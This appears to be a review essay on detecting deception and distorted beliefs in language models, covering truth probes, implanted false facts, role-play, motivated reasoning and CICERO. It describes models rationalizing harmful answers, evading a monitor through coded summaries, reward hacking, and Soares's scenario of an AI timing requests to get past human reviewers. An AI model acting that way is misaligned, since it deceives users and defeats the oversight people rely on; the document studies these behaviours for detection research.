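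The older probes had partly learned to detect obedience. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the older probes ranked wrong answers that followed the bracket instruction above correct answers that didn't, and the exception gave reversed scores on several other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided the problem by adding training examples in which the prompt required a false answer, while labelling each answer by whether it was factually correct. Their probe also worked on two Gemma models, though fictional characters remained the hardest.

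### Drift over a conversation

Training on inverted answers does not always keep a probe stable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on ordinary questions and on the same questions after the user had announced an "opposite day" when every answer should be reversed. They then replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model began describing the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

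At various points, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions and measured how well the probe separated the factual answers from the others. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

A negative margin means that the probe favours the false answers. The margin stayed roughly constant for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in the same way, so a detector looking for a mismatch between the probe's results and those answers would have found none. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

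A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. Its labels are more debatable, though, because "no" is counted as the factual answer to whether a language model has subjective experience.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying knowledge. When they scripted an argument between two models about consciousness, the probe's readings switched with the side the model was playing. A science-fiction story on the same subject, clearly presented as a story, had much less effect. A script written by another model had about as much effect as a real conversation with Gemma, so the reversals did not require Gemma to have generated the text itself.

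These reversals are hard to reconcile with the success of von Klinski and colleagues' probe. Both teams included inverted answers in training and tested Gemma 3 27B, yet only von Klinski and colleagues' probe kept tracking the assistant's view. Von Klinski and colleagues set up each character with a short prompt and a single question, and say that long conversations remain to be tested. They also took activations from the end of the answer, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took them at the word "yes" or "no". Running the first team's probe on the second team's conversations would help show whether the conversation had changed the model's representation of truth or only the meaning of one direction.

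Either way, the conversation does not change the model's weights, so the truth should be available again in a new conversation. A probe that fails to detect an overridden truth in the original conversation can therefore still detect it easily in a new one.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to be overridden in this way. They showed a small Qwen model documents about many false facts, stating each fact in a marked section of the prompt before the document about it. They then tested the model by putting new false facts in that section. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. The trained model did so 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The researchers chose a training rate that left the model's answers unchanged when the section was absent.

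Inside the marked section, a false fact produced no more signs of falsity in the J-lens than a true one, though it produced many in the original model. The model might still have represented the falsity in a form the lens can't detect. The belief was also easier to argue away than one implanted by documents about that fact alone. But this is the clearest example of a truth missing from an internal reading in one context but intact in others.

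### Models with outdated worldviews

Some training moves a representation only part of the way. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using 15 historical characters. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted. Darwin, for instance, would have agreed that light travels through an invisible substance, the luminiferous aether. They compared these with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

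They used four methods to make a model adopt a character:

1. They described the character in the system prompt.
2. They gave up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character.
4. They used Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer responses that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

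For comparison, the study also examined models with emergent misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also tested the models' commitment by starting a model off with a false claim, then either replying that many experts disagree or asking a question whose answer depended on the claim.

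| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are not perfectly comparable. The figure for Open Character Training is the shift in claims the character would accept minus the shift in claims it would reject. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from different statements, which denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible.

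When asked about its identity, the model trained on in-character answers gave answers that fit the character 98% of the time. Yet its internal representation of the character's false beliefs had hardly changed. When challenged, it often withdrew a claim while staying in character, as the real Darwin might have done on hearing new evidence. It defended true statements 65% of the time.

After this training, the outdated claims averaged 0.43 on the probe's scale, just below the midpoint. Training had added only 0.05, so the original model must already have placed them well above ordinary falsehoods, perhaps because they sound plausible or because old texts assert them. In the two-number example, 0.43 corresponds to a first number of −0.28, which gives a score of

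$$4 \times (-0.28) = -1.12$$

The probe still classifies the average claim as false, but only narrowly. Individual claims vary around that average, so many probably score as true. A partial shift can therefore cause a probe to misclassify some claims even when the average shift is small.

The system prompt and the biographical questions lowered the probe's scores for both kinds of falsehood, but less for claims the character would accept. The model evidently distinguishes false claims the character believes from other falsehoods. A separate probe separated the two groups with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore seems to represent "people of this era believed it" separately from "it is true", which helps explain how it can play Darwin without adopting his beliefs about physics.

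Open Character Training went further, moving the character's false beliefs towards "true" and making the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern facts. The model defended 62% of the claims the character would accept but only 13.5% of comparable falsehoods.

The emergently misaligned model's defence of false claims is harder to interpret. It defended them on every topic tested, including neutral ones, but its internal shift was more specific. Denials of atrocities and praise for their perpetrators moved furthest towards "true", even though the training was about medicine, while simple neutral facts hardly moved.

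Some training also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was 0.97 after training on answers in character, 0.58 in the misaligned model and 0.40 after Open Character Training. At the later of the two layers examined, a retrained probe measured the shift from Open Character Training at 0.20, while the original probe measured 0.04. For atrocity denial in the misaligned model, the original probe measured 0.48 and the retrained probe 0.29. A developer who keeps using an old probe could therefore underestimate or overestimate a distortion.

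Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is. Von Klinski and colleagues add that the statements appeared in the user's messages, so it is unclear whether the models would have made them. Rescoring the statements as the model's own messages did not significantly change the results. Claims with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

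The researchers conclude that adopting a character leaves the model in an intermediate state, "neither straightforwardly honest nor deceptive". That description fits Open Character Training best. Their phrase "role-play is shallow" seems more accurate for prompting and for training on in-character answers, because the model's internal representation of the truth remained largely intact while it played the character.

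### When there was no truth to find

A model may also give a false answer because it never had the truth, as with events after the end of its training data. This can also happen, less obviously, with questions about the model's own hidden choices, which may have no answer until someone asks.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly pick one of ten numbers or named things and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, and continued the original game without that question. The "probing" in the title refers to this questioning, not to reading activations.

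In nearly every game, the model changed its answer at least once. GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of turns when the items were numbers and on 23% when they were named things. Its replies in the main game could still be consistent, because several items often fitted all the replies so far. Models kept to their choice when the researchers wrote it into the conversation.

Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as drift in the model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov disputes this because a model questioned afterwards can make up an answer that seems to reveal an earlier choice. If the model never picked an item, it had no belief that could drift. He accepts that models can contain such representations but thinks showing one here would require evidence from activations.

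The dispute affects what a lie detector could find. If the model had settled on 7 and later named 4, its activations might show a mismatch. If it had not settled on any number, "I picked 4" would be false, but the model would not be concealing a true answer. A probe score near zero might indicate that the model has no view, but a probe that outputs only "true" or "false" would hide this.

### Who supplied the falsehood?

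In most of these experiments, the researchers introduced the falsehood by writing the documents, choosing the characters and scripting the conversations. Philosophers can count the official as self-deceived because she planted the false records for her future self to find. A model trained on 40,000 forged documents is more like an investigator who finds the records and believes them.

The implanted recent events also fail one of Mele's four conditions for self-deception, that the person's evidence supports the opposite belief better. All the evidence the model had seen supported the falsehood. The blatant falsehoods come closer to meeting this condition, because the model had read a great deal of accurate physics. But no motive led it to discount that physics, since the change came from the large amount of contrary text the researchers gave it.

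Emergent misalignment is a partial exception, since nobody trained those models on false history. They were trained on bad medical advice, and the distortion spread from there to history. This appears to be a side effect of the training, and there is no sign that the models were rewarded for believing the false history. Jose and Stastny did reward their models for cheating, but only after supplying the convenient belief about cheating.

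Researchers could test Trivers's theory more closely by rewarding a model for a convenient falsehood without giving it documents that assert the falsehood. For example, they could reward a model for reassuring customers about a product whose faults it has learned about. If a probe that had classified "this product has no faults" as false began to classify it as true, while still working on unrelated facts, the reward would have distorted the model's internal representation as well as what it told customers.

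## What can still be detected when no accurate representation is stored

Once training has made a model represent a faulty product as faultless, a lie detector that looks for a mismatch inside the model won't find one. A developer can still compare the model with an earlier version or with itself in another context, observe its behavior, look for bias in how it reached its view, and check its claims against external evidence.

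### Earlier versions and other contexts

To use an earlier version, developers need a copy saved before the distortion and a list of claims to compare. They also have to separate distortion from the general effects of training. Suppose a probe gives claim $s$ the score $p_0(s)$ in the old model and $p_1(s)$ in the new one, and let $C$ be a set of false claims on unrelated subjects. A simple measure is

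$$D(s) = \big[p_1(s) - p_0(s)\big] - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[p_1(c) - p_0(c)\big]$$

A large $D$ means that the claim moved further towards "true" than the others did. Sturgeon and colleagues found that training can rotate the truth direction, so researchers should retrain the probe for each version. Even then, $D$ shows only that the model now represents the claim differently. Training on a true report that the manufacturer had repaired the fault could also produce a large $D$, so someone still has to find out which version is right.

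An earlier copy of the model doesn't help if the model never learned the truth. Questioning the model in another context may reveal a truth that the current context overrides, and it can expose an error even when researchers don't know the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests of 15 leading models on pairs of logically opposite questions. If a model answers that X is larger than Y and also that Y is larger than X, at least one answer is wrong, even if the reasoning for each looks coherent. The contradictions could arise because the model recalls different facts each time, but the study gives several reasons to think that models often choose an answer first and then justify it.

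A contradiction between a model's answers does not prove that the model knew better. Shkolnikov applies his objection about later questioning to a study by Wu and colleagues, who took a model's answer to a simpler question as evidence of what it had believed while answering a harder one. The objection matters for anyone accusing the model of lying, but less for someone looking for distortions, who has found a claim worth checking either way. Looking for contradictions would not detect a false view that the model holds consistently.

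### Conduct that depends on the truth

If the potted plants in Pinker's example always survived freezing nights despite the faulty thermometer, something in the house would have to be responding to the real temperature.

The same reasoning applies to a model that calls a product faultless. Suppose the product fails in one of its five modes, and the model picks a mode for each demonstration. If it picked at random, the chance of avoiding the faulty mode 20 times in a row would be

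$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

Such a run would be good evidence that information about the fault affects the model's choices. It would be weaker evidence that the model has a belief about the fault, because training might have produced a habit of avoiding that mode.

Smith and colleagues discuss a case of this kind from earlier research. A model was trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. Nationality clearly influenced the summaries, but Smith and colleagues say it would take further investigation to tell whether the model was planning to conceal this or had acquired a reflex.

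In the faulty product example, researchers could move the fault to another mode and record the change in the documentation. A model that avoided the old mode out of habit would keep avoiding it, while one that relied on the fault's location would avoid the new mode instead.

These tests require tasks in which a model relying on the truth would act differently from one relying on the falsehood. They find nothing when the falsehood affects everything the model does. Such a model would choose the faulty mode about one time in five, and the product would fail in front of the customer.

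### Traces of a biased process

On the biased-processing account, a self-deceiver may never form an accurate belief, but the biased handling of evidence can still leave traces. When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can look for those traces in the text.

Howe and Carroll (2025) produced motivated reasoning through reinforcement learning in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B on five tasks. One rewarded complying with harmful requests, and the others rewarded always recommending the same kind of option, such as the safe choice over the risky one or an immediate payoff over a larger, delayed one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-scoring ones. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward did not depend on the model's reasoning.

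Howe and Carroll then tested each model with a prompt whose principles required the opposite behaviour. With more training, the models followed the principles less and reinterpreted them more. One model, told to favour long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). When a researcher rated 50 examples by hand, the scores matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and were within a point in 46. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B was a much worse monitor. In a growing number of cases, it flagged a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. Gemini did this in at most 2 of about 60 cases per task.

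The experiment has some weaknesses. On four of the tasks, Howe and Carroll prompted the model for its preferred answer before taking it through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. A stricter prompt generally produced more compliance and a less regular trend. They also ran each experiment only once.

Still, the design shows whether the reward caused the bias, which the bias alone would not show. Models rewarded for caution and models rewarded for risk used the same set of questions, and each came to generate arguments for the option its training had favoured. Kunda's study of caffeine drinkers had a similar logic, since the bias appeared only in readers with something at stake.

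Without such a comparison, a biased process is weak evidence of a motive. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for how models revise their beliefs, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking almost eliminated the bias in one model for one type of reasoning. Nothing suggests that training had rewarded those models for particular conclusions. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), however, repeated four studies of political reasoning and found that models given no persona did not appear to imitate the human pattern.

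Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A text is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A motivated text could be a faithful record of a distorted process, and the model could sincerely believe it. A lie detector would then find nothing, but a reader who compared the argument with the principles could still see the distortion.

Howe and Carroll put the principles in the prompt, but Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained rules into a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that came in a particular format. It learned to do this about as well as the original model, though more slowly. Before 92% of its harmful answers, it reasoned that its rules did not cover the request. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no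 justification.

The trained model had apparently narrowed its rules without forgetting them, as Sackeim and Gur might expect, since a model would be unlikely to argue with a rule it no longer represented. If so, the traces may fade as a distortion becomes complete, because a model that assumed the rule did not apply would not need to argue with it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a model still identified certain tricks as cheating but described its own use of them as preventing cheating.

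### Finding the bias in activations

The written reasoning may also omit what caused the bias. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for it in activations instead. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that an expert favours answer A. They called a response motivated if the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and aligned if the model would have chosen the hinted answer without the hint. They left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

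Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUROC of 65–82%. These early probes separated motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full text, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better. In one Qwen model, a probe identified which answer the hint favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end.

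These probes target the hint's influence, so they could work even if the model had no accurate representation of the question. They need labels, which come from comparing the model's answers with and without the hint. The bias in these tests came from text in the prompt. When bias comes from training, the prompt may contain no hint for a probe to recover, and nobody has shown that the method works in that case. Howe and Carroll suggest activation probes as a possible defence but did not test them.

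Other studies find that models often settle on an answer before they write out a case for it:

- Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a model would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing activations along the decision's direction reversed the behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the reversed decision.
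- Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read final answers from activations well before a monitor could infer them from the text, especially on easy questions. On hard ones, the models seemed to be working the answer out.

An early answer is not necessarily a biased one, since a model that simply remembers a fact has no need to deliberate.

A bias can also be spread across a piece of reasoning so that no single step looks wrong. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) chose 40 questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and cut it off after each sentence in turn. They pasted each fragment after the same question without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The longer the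 fragment, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. An auditor could detect that difference across many texts but could not use it to show that any one of them was biased.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

A belief that did not come from evidence may also respond strangely to new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, study this with a coin whose bias is unknown. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, an ideal observer who began with no preference predicts heads with probability

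$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose two observers start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. One sees one head in two tosses, the other sees 20 heads in 40, and both predict heads with probability 0.5. If each then sees 12 heads in 16 more tosses, the first observer's prediction rises to 14/20, or 0.70, while the second's rises only to 33/58, or 0.57, because the second had more evidence for the same initial belief.

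Li and colleagues measure this amount as

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

where $m$ is the number of new tosses, $a$ is how strongly the final prediction still depends on the old information, and $S$ is how strongly it depends on the new tosses. For an ideal observer, $w$ equals the number of earlier tosses.

The researchers also created a belief by editing activations. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses erased it, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a model with a different architecture, the edited belief persisted.

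Ordinary beliefs had the wrong weight too. Across nine models, a written record of 64 tosses had the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and a summary of the same tosses had the weight of between 9 and 151. An odd weight therefore can't identify a belief as implanted. When models wrote out the counts first, both forms had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, so an auditor should have a model set out its evidence before testing how firmly it holds a view. All of these beliefs came from the prompt or from edited activations, and beliefs learned in training may behave differently.

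### Checking claims against the world

An engineer can find a fault by testing the product, regardless of what the model represents. Testing is the only one of the four sources of evidence that doesn't require the truth to have left a trace in the model. It also works when the model has lost track of its own task. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that models defended implanted false beliefs about what a user had asked for, so the remaining check was to compare the output with the original request.

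One false claim does not distinguish a distortion from an ordinary mistake, but the direction of many errors might. If a model's mistakes about a product were equally likely to flatter it or to do it down, the chance that at least 18 out of 20 would be flattering is

$$\frac{190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0002$$

The assumption of even odds needs checking, because the model may have been trained on more advertising than criticism before reward training began. A better baseline is the model's errors before reward training.

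Outside checks fail on the questions where developers most want a model's help. The owner of the stolen diamond, for example, sees only the thief's recording. Some forecasts take years to test, and a model's reasons for an action may leave no record outside the network.

### What a model loses with the truth

Distortion removes some of the danger as well as the evidence, because a model can't plan around a fact it no longer stores. To hide a product's fault from inspectors, a model would need to represent where the fault is and which tests would reveal it. A model that represents the product as faultless has no reason to falsify a test report and no information about which figure to change.

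Neither harm nor deception always requires a plan, though. A customer who trusts a false assurance about brakes is in danger whether or not the model believes it. As an example of deception without a plan, Smith and colleagues give the stick insect, whose body fools predators without the insect deciding anything. Training could likewise select phrases that reassure inspectors, even if the model has no representation of what the phrases conceal. But a stick insect can't change its disguise when a predator learns to see through it, and a model that doesn't represent the truth would have similar trouble adapting to an inspection its training hadn't covered.

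How much safer a model is without an accurate representation depends on which truth it lacks. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained produced arguments that a rule did not apply, but they still had the information needed to give a harmful answer. A model with a false belief about what it is allowed to do can still plan competently, though it might be easier to catch because it would have less reason to hide its actions.

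### Truths that a model can work out again

The argument is weakest when a model lacks a conclusion but still represents the facts that imply it. Suppose it represents a part as safe up to 80°C and the space around the part as reaching 95°C, but has never combined the two facts. A probe for "this part will fail" finds nothing while the model reassures a customer. If the model later has to choose a day for a demonstration, it may infer the danger and pick a cool day. To detect this, developers would have to apply the probe while the model was choosing, or test beforehand whether it could draw the conclusion.

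Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a more troubling version in a 2023 essay on "deep deceptiveness". He imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deception. Long instructions cause delays because human operators stop to review them, but the AI can't think about the review directly. As it usually does with stubborn problems, it translates this one into an abstract problem about a network of points and weighted connections. A general search finds a solution that, translated back, gets past the reviewers by waiting for a particular weekday and sending about a dozen small requests first.

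None of these steps looks deceptive, and each is useful for honest work. Soares argues that evading review would help the AI reach its goal, and that this is a fact about the world. It remains true after the thought is removed from the network, so a capable problem-solver may discover it again in another way. Training the AI not to combine its methods in new ways would prevent this, but would also make it much less capable.

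Soares calls the story fanciful, and it illustrates a risk but isn't based on an experiment. The network in his story still contains points that stand for the operators and weights that stand for how carefully each one checks, so information about the audience survives in an unfamiliar form. A probe trained on ordinary statements would probably miss it, but a method that could translate the abstract problem might find it. The outcome would also be visible from outside the network, because the requests that got past review would follow a pattern.

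Meta built the program CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private, then move at the same time, and don't have to keep their promises. A participant in an online debate about interpretability said that CICERO never lies about its intentions but attacks its allies when its intentions change. If so, deception would require only a false prediction of one's own future behaviour, and a search of the program's internals at the time of the promise would find no lie.

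Another participant replied that a competent planner must have considered the betrayal. It compares possible moves, so researchers with good enough tools could read the value it gave to each. If $V_t(\text{keep})$ and $V_t(\text{betray})$ are those values on turn $t$, the margin

$$V_t(\text{keep}) - V_t(\text{betray})$$

is positive when CICERO makes a sincere promise and negative when it breaks it. A small positive margin would be a warning that the promise is unreliable.

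CICERO's planner must represent the betrayal by the time it chooses it, but may not have done so when the promise was made. If the planner looks only a short way ahead, it might first evaluate the attack several turns later. CICERO also has a separate language component that writes messages from the current plan, without information about the alternatives. Examining that component would therefore reveal less than examining the planner.

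The record does not fit well with the idea that CICERO was sincere but changed its plans. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes a game in which CICERO agreed with Germany to move against England and then offered England its protection. A later change of plan can't explain that promise. It is also unclear how much CICERO's messages contributed to its success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that CICERO won 20 of 24 games and describes its strategy as superhuman, but gives a less certain assessment of its communication. The number of wins is also less impressive than it sounds, because each game had only two to four human players and copies of CICERO filled the other seats.

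If a player's promises really were sincere, the most useful evidence would be how often it kept them. Developers could measure this by running the system through many simulated games, and they would not need to find a lie in any of them.
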